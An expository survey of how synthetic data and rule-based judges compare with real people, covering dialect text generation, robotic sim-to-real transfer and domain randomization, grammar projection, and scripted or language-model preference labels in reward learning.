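A less accurate tool for detecting dialect features may be preferable if it is independent of the models being tested. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* compares features in real conversation with those in continuations written by language models. One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also the best detector of AAVE features, scoring 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed features and false alarms. To avoid using a model to judge its own output, the researchers instead counted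 features with an older, unrelated program that scored 0.73. The program found at least one of five features in 14 of 100 human turns, but in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated ones.

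## When does training on simulated data carry over to real people?

Synthetic text that differs measurably from real text can still be useful for training, as random spelling errors sometimes were for translation. Roboticists have also long trained robots in simulators that often only roughly resemble the world. Their methods suggest when training on rule-generated language should carry over to real people.

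### The gap in robotics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate an object, such as a cube or a cone, on a table from a single camera image. All the training images of the table came from a simulator. The networks' errors were 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images but around 1.5 cm on real ones. This is an example of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the real world.

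One remedy is to calibrate the simulator by measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator until the two match. Tobin and colleagues consider this slow and prone to error, and it cannot correct for anything the simulator leaves out, such as worn parts or slack in the gears. For language, calibration means applying each rule as often as its pattern occurs in real data. Pratapa and colleagues did this by matching the rate of language switching in their synthetic English–Spanish sentences to that of real tweets. This corrects how often a pattern appears, but it doesn't add patterns that the rules can't produce.

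### Making reality look like one more simulation

Tobin and colleagues used another remedy, domain randomization, which trains a network on many varied simulations instead of one accurate one. For each training image, their program randomly changed the colours and patterns of every surface, the lights and the camera's position, and put up to ten objects besides the target on the table. The patterns were deliberately crude, such as a checkerboard in two random colours. If the simulated scenes vary enough, a real scene should look to the network like another simulated one. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

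Randomization depends on the real case lying within the range the simulations cover. The table shows the average error in centimetres on real images when the researchers removed one source of variation from training.

| Training images | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Camera fixed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

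Leaving other objects out of training made little difference when the real object was alone, but quadrupled the error when other objects were on the table.

Training can carry over even when the simulated range does not include an exact copy of the real scene. In another test, the robot picked up a can of Spam from among other food items in 9 of 10 attempts, although the training images had shown the can only among geometric shapes. By analogy, training a language model on some unfamiliar spellings might help it handle others, but would not necessarily help it handle unfamiliar grammar.

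### How wide should the range be?

A wider range of simulated conditions is more likely to include the real case. However, *Phys2Real* (2025), which covers robots that handle objects, notes that randomized training often produces averaged behaviour. The robot copes with many conditions but does less well in each than a robot adapted to that condition.

One way around this is to let the system adapt during each episode. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) assumes that one simulator is drawn at random at the start of each training episode, and looks for the best behaviour that can depend on everything so far in the episode. A robot could then use its first few steps to estimate how slippery the floor is. Similarly, a language generator could draw one speaker for each conversation, so that a model can use the first few sentences to interpret the rest. Han's generator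 drew a new density of dialect for every sentence, which gives a model much less information for interpreting later sentences.

Another approach combines both remedies by using real data to choose the range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, explain why this should help. When every simulator is equally likely, one existing guarantee allows a performance loss that grows roughly with the cube of the number of simulators, so doubling the number allows about eight times the loss. They instead fit a distribution of simulator settings to recordings of the real system, and prove that with enough data it approaches the true settings. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves a related result for a simple class of control problems, showing that randomization over a well-chosen range eventually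 improves with more data at the best possible rate.

The proof by Fickinger and colleagues assumes that the real system is one of the simulators and that no mixture of other settings would produce the same data. This can be reasonable for one robot, but a population of speakers has no single true setting. Their method chooses the distribution of settings that maximises

the sum, over all observations, of log(average probability of that observation across the settings)

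If each observation is one sentence, this formula has the same weakness as a classifier that processes one sentence at a time. Unless researchers group the sentences by speaker, it cannot distinguish a population in which everyone leaves out "is" 40% of the time from one in which half the speakers leave it out 10% of the time and the other half 70%.

### A limit on the error

A more general result covers any two sources of data, with no need for a simulator. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model that chooses between two answers. Applied to synthetic and real data, their bound is

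error on real data ≤ error on synthetic data + ½ × distance between the two + combined error of the best single model

For example, suppose a program has to decide whether a writer sounds certain. It trains on rule-generated AAVE messages and then processes real ones.

- **Error on synthetic data:** The program gets 5% of new synthetic messages wrong.
- **Distance:** Half the distance is the largest difference between the two sets of data in how often any two models of the chosen type disagree. Suppose 12% of real messages contain "finna" ("about to"), which the rules never produce. Two models might disagree on all of these messages and agree on everything else, so they would disagree on 12% of the real messages and none of the synthetic ones. If no other pair of models gives a larger difference, this term is 12%.
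- **Best single model:** The rules in VALUE can turn "I'll probably be late" into "I'll def be late". The synthetic label is "uncertain", but a real writer of the same words is usually certain, so no model can get both right. If such messages make up 4% of each set and the best model makes no other mistakes, its errors on the two sets add up to 4%.

The program's error on real messages can therefore be at most 5% + 12% + 4%, or 21%.

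Researchers can estimate the distance without labelling any real messages, by training a classifier to tell real messages from synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, half the distance is 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is that of the best classifier of the relevant type. Here, that classifier would classify every message with "finna" as real and all the others as synthetic. It would be right 56% of the time, so half the distance is 12%. The last term is harder to estimate, because it depends on the correct labels for real messages.

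The bound is more useful for explaining errors than for predicting them, because the full version includes a correction for estimating the distance from samples, and that correction can be large. Even with 10,000 messages from each source and a very simple family of models (one with a VC dimension, a measure of complexity, of 10), it adds about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Training can still succeed when the distance is large, because the bound only limits how bad the result can be. Tobin and colleagues trained networks on garish images that a classifier could probably tell from photographs almost every time, yet the networks worked on images of real tables.

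### Using a grammar as a simulator

Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, tested the comparison with robotics directly. They treated a small grammar as the simulator and real requests as the world. Their method has four steps:

1. A developer writes a grammar that produces at least one sentence for every request the system should handle, along with its meaning. For example, it pairs "meeting that has the largest start time" with a database query.
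2. A model learns to turn these synthetic sentences into queries.
3. When a person types "show me the meeting starting latest in the day", the program uses BERT to represent this and the synthetic sentences as lists of numbers. It then picks the synthetic sentence whose numbers are most similar.
4. The model interprets that synthetic sentence instead of the real one.

The third step, projection, relaxes the condition that real requests must fall within the simulated range. The grammar only has to contain a paraphrase of each real request.

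The researchers tried this on eight sets of questions about subjects such as restaurants and housing. All the test questions came from people. The table shows how often each method produced exactly the right query, averaged over the eight sets.

| Training data | Basic model | Basic model with BERT | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 19% | 35% | 37% |
| Real | 27% | 42% | not applicable |

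Projection did at least as well as the best model trained on real questions in three of the eight sets (blocks, housing and restaurants). It did much worse in others, such as social networks, where it scored 28% against 42%. On average, both produced the wrong query more often than the right one, with error rates of 63% for projection and 58% for the best real-trained model.

The rules also explain only part of the success. BERT had already learned from a large amount of real text, and adding it to the basic model improved the results of synthetic training almost as much as projection did. The method therefore depends on that real text, even though it needs no real examples of the task.

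### When the nearest sentence is the wrong one

Marzoev and colleagues also tested the method on instructions for an agent in a simple grid world. They showed people videos of the agent and asked them to write instructions that would make a robot do the same. The agent completed 63% of the tasks with projection, compared with 56% with the basic model trained on synthetic instructions. Training the basic model further on 2,048 real instructions raised its score only to 59%.

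Some projections changed the meaning. "Go through the yellow door and pick up the red ball" can end up close to "go through the red door and pick up the yellow ball" because the two contain the same words. The researchers therefore added a score for how well individual phrases matched, which raised the success rate from 59% to 63%. But too much weight on phrases can match the first instruction to "put the red ball next to the yellow door", which contains both of the right phrases but is a different task.

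Every video showed a task that the grammar could already describe, so the test covered variation in how people phrase a request but not in what they ask for. Projection also discards differences between speakers by design. This is useful for carrying out an instruction, but it removes the information a researcher would need to study how people differ.

### The 54-point gap for drones

Marzoev and colleagues cite a gap of over 54 percentage points for drone instructions to show how badly training on synthetic data can transfer. They describe it as the difference between models trained on synthetic data and models trained on real requests, but the original experiments measured something else.

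In *Following High-level Navigation Instructions on a Simulated Quadcopter with Imitation Learning* (Blukis, Brukhim and colleagues, 2018), a model flying a simulated drone succeeded 79.20% of the time on development data, where the instructions came from templates, such as "go to the right side of the rock". In *Mapping Navigation Instructions to Continuous Control Actions with Position-Visitation Prediction* (Blukis, Misra and colleagues, 2018), the same type of model succeeded 24.36% of the time on instructions written by people.

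This compares a task with template instructions to one with human instructions. It does not show how well a model trained on templates follows human instructions. The tasks also differed in other ways. The first required the drone to stop on the correct side of a landmark and within 6 metres of it, in a field 30 metres wide. The second required it to stop within 5 metres of where a human demonstration ended, in a field 50 metres wide. The gap suggests that human instructions are much harder than templates, but some of it may come from the harder flying task. A newer model reached 41.21% on the human instructions.

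### Inventing dialects

The closest match to domain randomization in language is a method that invents dialects. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) randomly altered the sounds, suffixes and small grammatical words of a major language to create artificial relatives, then trained translation models on these and tested them on real related varieties. The changes are consistent within each artificial dialect. In one example, the Indonesian word "beberapa" ("several") becomes "veverofu" both times it appears.

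For varieties that an existing translation model handled poorly, training on artificial dialects raised BLEU scores by 4.1 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for training on completely random changes. For relatives of Italian, the gains were 11.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. The method helped little with varieties very far from the major language, such as Samoan and Tagalog, which were probably outside the range of the artificial dialects. It also helped little with very close ones, such as Malay, where the model had less room to improve.

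More variation among the artificial dialects did not clearly help. One version set them all about as far from the major language as real relatives are on average, and another spread them over ten distances. The single distance gave a larger gain with one model (4.1 points against 3.5) and the same gain with another (3.2 points).

Srivastava and Chiang (2026) found in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* that cruder changes can work too. They gave Llama 2, a language model from 2023, further training on standard German, Italian and Arabic, with or without alterations, and tested it on real dialects. Changing at most one random letter per word gave the best average score on six of nine tasks and usually beat a version of the sound changes from *DialUp!*.

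The benefit of random letter changes depended on how the dialects differed from the standard. In the German data, they differed largely in spelling, and random letter changes can cover some of that variation. The score for identifying what a user wanted rose from 61.1% to 65.4% with extra training on unaltered text, and to 71.2% when the text had random letter changes. Arabic dialects differ more in vocabulary and grammar, and random letter changes are unlikely to produce a dialect word. The score for identifying the topic of an Arabic sentence rose from 73.9% to 76.8% with unaltered text and to 77.6% with letter changes, so most of the gain came from extra training on standard Arabic.

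### Synthetic dialects and real voices

In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) trained models without any real dialect speech, then tested them on it. To create "pseudo-dialects" for training, they used a language model rather than hand-written rules to rewrite standard sentences in named dialects, including 20 from Japan. A synthetic voice trained on the standard language read the results aloud. The table shows BLEU scores for translating real dialect speech into English.

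| Added to the training data | Japanese | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.21 | 22.37 | 11.61 |
| Synthetic standard speech | 25.38 | 31.57 | 11.72 |
| Synthetic dialect speech | 26.24 | 32.47 | 11.67 |

The comparison with synthetic standard speech separates the effect of dialect from the effect of extra data. In German, the score rose by 10.1 points, but standard speech alone accounted for 9.2 of them. In Japanese, dialect speech added 0.86 points, and in Chinese it added nothing. The researchers suggest that the Chinese result arose because Chinese characters don't show how a dialect pronounces a word, so the synthetic voice read them much like standard Mandarin.

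Two errors in Japanese came from vocabulary and pronunciation missing from the training data. The trained system failed to translate "gameru", which means "pick up" in Kanazawa, because the language model never used the word when it should have. The system also missed the standard word "aka" ("red") when someone said it with a Tsugaru accent.

Having the system write out the sentence in the standard language before translating it produced a larger improvement. This step resembles projection, which replaces a real request with a synthetic one. It raised the score to 28.26 for Japanese and 16.37 for Chinese, but lowered it to 30.73 for German.

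### Where people are not like robots

Randomization works best when the things that vary are independent of one another and of the right answer. For example, a robot can't infer the lighting from the colour of a table, and repainting the table doesn't move the cube. Neither condition holds reliably for language.

Features of speech often occur together. If rules apply each feature independently, as Multi-VALUE's do, they may almost never produce the combination found in a common kind of speaker, even if that combination is within their range. DROPO, an existing method that Fickinger and colleagues describe, partly solves the equivalent problem in robotics by fitting the correlations between simulator settings as well as their averages. Doing the same for speech would require recordings of many features from each of many speakers.

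Changing words can also change the right answer. Srivastava and Chiang replaced at most 5% of word pieces at random in one of their training methods, because this distorts meaning much more than changing letters does. This limits how much vocabulary a designer can safely randomize, even though missing words caused some of the clearest failures in the dialect tests. In the bound, more random vocabulary might reduce the distance between synthetic and real text but raise the error of the best single model.

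People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Unlike a cube that a detector misses, a person whom a speech system misunderstands may repeat the request, rephrase it or switch to a more standard form. Foxy Boston and the teenagers in Alim's study spoke differently to different listeners, and they might have spoken differently again to a machine. The bound can't show how speakers adapt because it compares two fixed sets of data. Nor can the tests by Mitsumori and colleagues, which used recordings that other researchers had made years earlier. That would require a trial in which people talk to the system and hear its replies.

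## What is lost when a rule plays the part of a human judge?

Rules can also replace the people who judge a system's behaviour. The clearest cases are robots and game-playing agents that learn from comparisons of short clips, because a single formula, called a scripted teacher, can judge the clips. When people label the same clips differently from the formula, either they have made a mistake or the formula has left something out.

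### The formula and its variants

Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic for a teacher always to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, so B-Pref also includes five variants of this basic teacher, each of which changes one thing. Two of them come from these formulas:

weighted total S = (last reward) + γ × (second-to-last reward) + γ² × (third-to-last reward) + …

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(S(A) − S(B))))

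The number γ controls the teacher's memory. At 1, every moment counts equally, and below 1, earlier moments count for less. The rationality parameter β controls how closely the teacher's choice follows the totals. At 0, the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, the teacher comes closer to always choosing the higher total.

Of the other three variants, one skips a question if neither clip reaches a minimum total, one declares a tie if the totals are close, and one reverses 10% of the labels to imitate mistakes.

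The table applies each teacher to the earlier pair of clips, in which A earned 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 (1.3 in total) and B earned 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 (1.1). The thresholds for skipping and ties are invented, and the other settings come from Lee and colleagues.

| Teacher | Setting | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | A |
| Random choice | β = 1 | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Short memory | γ = 0.9 | A (1.21 against 0.92) |
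| Skips questions | minimum total of 1.5 | none |
| Allows ties | totals within 0.25 | tie |
| Makes mistakes | 10% of labels reversed | A 90% of the time, B 10% |

The random teacher errs mostly on close pairs. If A led by 3 points instead of 0.2, the random teacher would choose B only 5% of the time, while the teacher that makes mistakes would still choose B 10% of the time. Short memory makes little difference over three moments, but in a clip of 100 moments, the last seven moments would get more than half the weight.

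A person might choose B for its strong start, but none of these teachers would, because γ can reduce the weight of early moments but not increase it. All six also use the same rewards, so they apply the same standard with different reliability.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with the teachers on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both methods often did badly with the two teachers that can give wrong labels. Ties and skipped questions did less harm, and on a four-legged robot they were more useful than perfect labels. This may be because a forced choice records a lead of 0.2 the same way as a lead of 20.

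### People who followed instructions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared a scripted teacher with people on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For most of the robot tasks, contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and gave 700 answers per task. Depending on the task, 700 human answers were worth about 350 to 700 scripted ones.

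Human judges did clearly better than the rule on one task, which used a four-legged robot called an "ant". The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

In most of the games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted ones. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained directly on the game's reward. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

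The human results are less certain than the scripted ones. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. One of the researchers, not a contractor, labelled two of the robot tasks.

The experiment also mostly tested how well people can apply a rule that someone has explained to them, rather than how they judge on their own, because the researchers told contractors what to look for. When comparing clips of a simulated cheetah, for example, contractors were to prefer the one in which it moved right faster. They were also told to judge only what happened in the clip, as the formula does. The researchers even removed from the rewards any penalty for using too much force, since a viewer can't see force.

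### The upside-down ant

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) found high rates of disagreement between people and a scripted teacher on every task it examined. In one pair of clips from a maze, the script preferred the ant closer to the goal, but the human judge preferred the other because the first had flipped over. In another pair, the script ignored a walking robot's fall.

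The researchers labelled the clips themselves, following written instructions to mark down robots that fell or went the wrong way. They then trained robots with three kinds of reward model. The standard kind scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The second also uses earlier moments to score each one, and the third, Preference Transformer, also learns which moments matter most. The table shows average scores (higher is better).

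| Tasks | Standard: script | Standard: people | With memory: script | With memory: people | Preference Transformer: script | Preference Transformer: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 26 | 20 | 39 | 24 | 50 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 80 | 62 | 86 | 71 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 77 | 73 | 73 | 69 | 78 | 75 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels on all three groups of tasks. Like the script, the standard model assumes that a clip is worth the sum of its moments, so scripted labels suit it unusually well. A test that uses only scripted labels can therefore overestimate how well such a model would do with human labels.

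Replacing human labels with scripted ones could also change which method looks best. For hopping and walking, the model with memory came first with scripted labels, while Preference Transformer came first with human labels. But this reversal depends on one dataset, where Preference Transformer's scores with scripted labels varied widely across eight runs (mean 39, standard deviation 29). Without that dataset, Preference Transformer comes first with both kinds of label.

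### A small gap on average

The difference was smaller in a more recent comparison. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a method that starts from ten labelled pairs of clips and labels thousands more by how closely they resemble those ten. Across seven datasets, robots trained this way averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones.

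Most of the gap comes from one dataset of a two-legged walking robot, where the scores were 108.1 and 90.8. The other six datasets averaged 73.7 and 72.9.

The result for the walking robot is odd because the human labels led to a lower score than no reward information. When Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero, the robot still scored 100.7, only about 7 points less than with the scripted labels. Half of the recorded movements came from an expert, so a robot could do well just by imitating them. On a dataset like this, even a good final score is weak evidence that the labels were good.

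The comparison also omits a dataset on which the script did badly. For one set of hopping data, Luu and colleagues used only human labels, because scripted labels remained ineffective with the methods they compared, even when there were many of them. But Kim and colleagues had found that all three of their models scored 10 to 51 points higher on the same data with scripted labels than with human ones. Whether a script is good enough seems to depend on the learning method as well as the task.

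### Noise and the wrong standard

More labels can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes that come from judges using the wrong standard. If nine judges each have an independent 10% chance of mislabelling a pair, the majority will be wrong only about once in 1,100 pairs. But if every judge looks only at distance from the goal, they will all prefer the upside-down ant, however many judges there are.

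A reward model is rarely trained on the same pair many times, but with enough labels it can average out random mistakes over similar pairs. Random mistakes still did harm in B-Pref because there were too few labels to do this.

It can be hard to tell which kind of error a dataset contains. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the task's reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset from a simulated robot hand, and in 55% in another. The paper treats these contradictions as noise. To study the effects of noise, the researchers added it to the labels for a four-legged robot. Every method they tested did worse as the share of wrong labels approached 50%.

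Judges who guessed at random would contradict the reward only about half the time. With 100 pairs, a 60% rate of contradiction is two standard deviations above that, and with more pairs the same rate would be even less likely to arise by chance. The judges may have misunderstood the task, or valued something that tends to conflict with its reward. Adding random errors to scripted labels would not reproduce either kind of disagreement.

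### Total reward or regret?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a specific mistake in the standard formula. They argue that people judge a clip less by the reward it contains than by how good the decisions in it are. They measure this by regret, which in a setting without chance events is

regret = best total possible from the start of the clip − (total earned in the clip + best total possible from its end)

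Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2, so a teacher that uses total reward has no preference. But the agent in the second clip has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains, the regret is 4 for the second clip and 0 for the first. With the same kind of random choice as before, a judge who uses regret would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

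The two standards can also produce opposite rankings. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip includes a penalty, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher total reward.

To find out which standard people use, the researchers taught volunteers a van-delivery game and then asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each formula's predictions of these preferences with a loss, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Total reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57.

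Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, but neither predicted them very well. Their losses correspond roughly to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% for regret and 54% for total reward. The van's best route was also deliberately hard to work out, so some people may have tried to judge by regret and got it wrong.

The choice of formula mattered most when there were few preferences. With about 180 or more, reward models based on either formula led to near-perfect driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. This comparison gave total reward an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences purely to help it. Without that batch, the total reward formula led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

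### What more labels cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that even infinitely many labels based on total reward can leave out information that an agent needs. In the example above, each step costs 1 point. If each step earned 1 point instead, the total for every two-step clip would rise by 4, and every comparison would come out the same. But an agent that earns a point per step should never finish the delivery. The learner can't determine from these labels which reward is correct. It could with labels based on regret, because regret depends on what the agent should do next.

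Perfect consistency can also remove information. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 points or losing 10, while the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average. If the prize were 9 points, it would lose half a point on average. A teacher that always picks the outcome with more points would rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last in both cases, so the learner couldn't tell from its choices whether the gamble was worth taking. If the teacher chose at random according to the formula with β, it would pick a win over the safe option more consistently when the win was larger, and the learner could work out the win's size. Some of the inconsistency in human choices may be useful in the same way, as long as people are less consistent when the options are closer.

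### How accurate must the model of people be?

No formula will describe people perfectly, so it matters whether a small error in the formula leads to a small error in what the system learns. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), for systems that infer a goal from people's actions instead of their comparisons. In one test, people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program that assumes players are competent could infer that they were aiming somewhere other than the pad.

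In the worst case, the answer is discouraging. Hong and colleagues proved that a tiny error in the model of people can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. But their proof uses an artificial person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a further condition, they proved that

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of people

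The model's error is how far its probabilities for each action are from the real ones, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. Halving the error halves this limit. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails.

Their experiments were also encouraging, because the inferred goal improved steadily as the program's model of the spacecraft players became more accurate. But the researchers had combined recordings from ten players into one simulated player, so the test shows what happens when a model is wrong about the average player, not what happens when players differ from one another.

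*Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person did much more damage than the differences between kinds of irrational behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may choose a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A program that assumes they saw both would underestimate how much they value the larger reward.

People's labels can also depend on what they think the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of choosing between a risky action and a safe one. Someone who expects the robot to handle what comes next may prefer the risky action, while someone with the same goals but less confidence in the robot prefers the safe one. The B-Pref teachers have no beliefs about the robot, so their labels can't differ for this reason.

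### Why researchers still use scripts

Scripts make it practical to repeat an experiment many times. Christiano and colleagues tested what happened when they removed parts of their method, using 700 scripted labels per run and five runs for each version of the robot experiments. Five of these versions relied on comparisons. People would have needed about 15 to 24 hours to label the comparisons for a single task at the contractors' usual speed of three to five seconds per answer.

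These tests revealed a problem that would probably also affect systems trained by people. When the reward model for the game Pong learned only from clips from early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The labels were correct, so the researchers could attribute the failure to the timing of the labels.

Scripts also let researchers control exactly what the learner is told. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses them only to build test data and never shows the learner the reward behind the labels, so that reward can serve as a known right answer.

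But a known right answer gives the script an advantage in comparisons with people. Most of the scores above measure how much of the task's reward a robot earns, and the scripted labels come from that same reward. Han's Korean word list had a similar problem, because it shared its words with the rules it was meant to test. If people care about something the reward omits, such as a natural way of walking, a robot that learns this from them may score lower.

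Scripts are also often unavailable for the tasks where human judgement is most useful. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human answers, and Kim and colleagues taught one to do double backflips using 300. Neither task came with a reward that a script could add up.

### Many judges, one formula

A scripted teacher also represents only one judge. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses scripted labels in its main tests and crowd labels in an appendix. The researchers built their method for a single judge and suggest that the crowd's labels may mix several patterns of preference, which the tested methods may struggle to capture.

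Random choice is a poor substitute for this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer a slow, steady robot and 40% always prefer a fast, unsteady one. A random teacher with β = 1 produces the same 60–40 split if the steady robot's total is 0.4 higher, so the two cases can't be distinguished with one label from each judge. But if each judge labels ten such pairs, each real judge will choose the same kind of robot all ten times, while only about 0.6% of the random ones will. Detecting this difference requires several labels from each judge and a record of who gave them.

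## Do synthetic preferences for language models keep human disagreement?

A scripted teacher can score a simulated robot's behavior by adding up the reward built into the simulation. Chatbot answers have no built-in reward, so developers who want preference data without people usually ask a language model to compare the answers. These labels are only partly rule-generated, since a person writes the instructions but the model determines how they apply to each pair.

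### Instructions for an artificial judge

The simplest instruction to the judge is to pick the better answer. Some developers instead give the judge written principles. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company trained its chatbot, Claude, on invented conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave.

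A rubric is more specific than a persona. It lists what the judge should look for, such as whether a reply corrects a false claim. A persona describes a person, such as a woman with a college degree, and the judge has to answer as she would.

Principles and rubrics apply the same standard to every pair of answers. Only personas try to reproduce differences between people.

### What happens to a 60% preference

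Reward models usually learn from labels through the formula given at the start, which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of the labels prefer A, the scores that fit them best satisfy

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. The gap between the scores then depends on how the developers collect the labels.

| Source of each label | Share of labels preferring A | Score gap |
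|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 60% | ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 |
| Majority vote of three people | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| Majority vote of nine people | 73.3% | 1.01 |
| A rule that always picks A | 100% | no limit |

When the rule generates the labels, a larger gap between scores always fits them slightly better, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. As a result, the reward model treats a 60–40 preference as a certainty.

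Accurate labels don't guarantee that the finished chatbot will reflect the split either. In the final stage, the chatbot earns the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. If it originally gave A and B equally often, and k is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off is to give them with odds of

(0.6/0.4)^(1/k)

When k is 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. When k is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a weight of 0.02 with human labels, which would make B extremely rare, but developers often stop training before the chatbot reaches this point.

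### Firm camps and undecided people

The 60% figure also doesn't show who disagrees. It could come from a population in which 60% of people always prefer a blunt answer and 40% always prefer a gentle one, or from one in which everyone chooses the blunt answer 60% of the time. As with the robot judges, one label from each person cannot distinguish these cases, and the score gap is 0.41 in both.

A chatbot that always gives the blunt answer satisfies everyone in the torn population 60% of the time, but in the divided population it always satisfies 60% of people and never satisfies the rest.

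Suppose that in a divided population, 60% of people always choose answer A and 40% always choose B, while in a torn population, each person has a 60% chance of choosing A every time they are asked. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time in both populations (0.6² + 0.4²). But one person asked twice gives the same answer 100% of the time in the divided population and 52% of the time in the torn one. A realistic simulation therefore needs to reproduce both how much people differ from one another and how often they contradict themselves.

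### Thirteen judges and a coin

Dubois and colleagues tried to simulate both. They wanted researchers to be able to compare training methods cheaply before paying for human labels, so training on synthetic preferences had to go wrong in the same ways as training on human ones. They collected human and synthetic preferences for pairs of answers to about 10,000 instructions and trained chatbots on each set.

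AlpacaFarm first used GPT-4 with a single prompt as a synthetic judge. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%). To add variety, AlpacaFarm then used a pool of 13 judges with different prompts. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older OpenAI model. Two of the GPT-4 judges had instructions to prefer long or short answers. Finally, to imitate people's inconsistency, a program reversed 25% of the pool's labels at random.

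The test was whether the simulation would show overoptimization, in which a chatbot's answers keep scoring higher with the reward model but people like them less. The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, so a program that writes 1,024 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one may pick an answer the reward model overrates.

With human labels, the chatbots improved at first and then got worse as training optimized them further for the score. The table shows which synthetic labels reproduced this pattern and how often a label from each source differed from the majority of three others.

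| Source of labels | Labels differing from the majority | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | yes |
| 13 judges, 25% of labels reversed | 43% | yes |
| 13 judges, no labels reversed | 26% | no |
| One GPT-4 judge | 10% | no |

A researcher who used the single judge would have concluded that optimizing harder for the score keeps helping. Choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than the main reinforcement learning method with the single judge, but it was worse with human labels. So the simulation was misleading even though its judge agreed with people as often as they agreed with one another.

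### What the reversed labels leave out

Most of the overoptimization came from the reversals. Adding them to a single GPT-4 judge also seemed to produce it, although the effect was strongest when the reversals were combined with the 13 judges. The researchers chose a reversal rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimization, which did not appear at 17.5%. The match with human data is therefore partly a result of tuning.

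Reversing some labels also limits a reward model's confidence. If a judge always prefers A to B, the gap between their scores grows without limit, but reversing a quarter of the labels leaves 75% for A and a gap of ln(3), or about 1.10.

Human disagreement is more than random noise. People presumably disagree more about a choice between two poems than about the capital of France, but a random reversal is equally likely on both questions. The simulated labels reproduce roughly how much people vary but not what that variation depends on. They also contain no group that consistently wants something different, so the experiment cannot show how such a group would fare.

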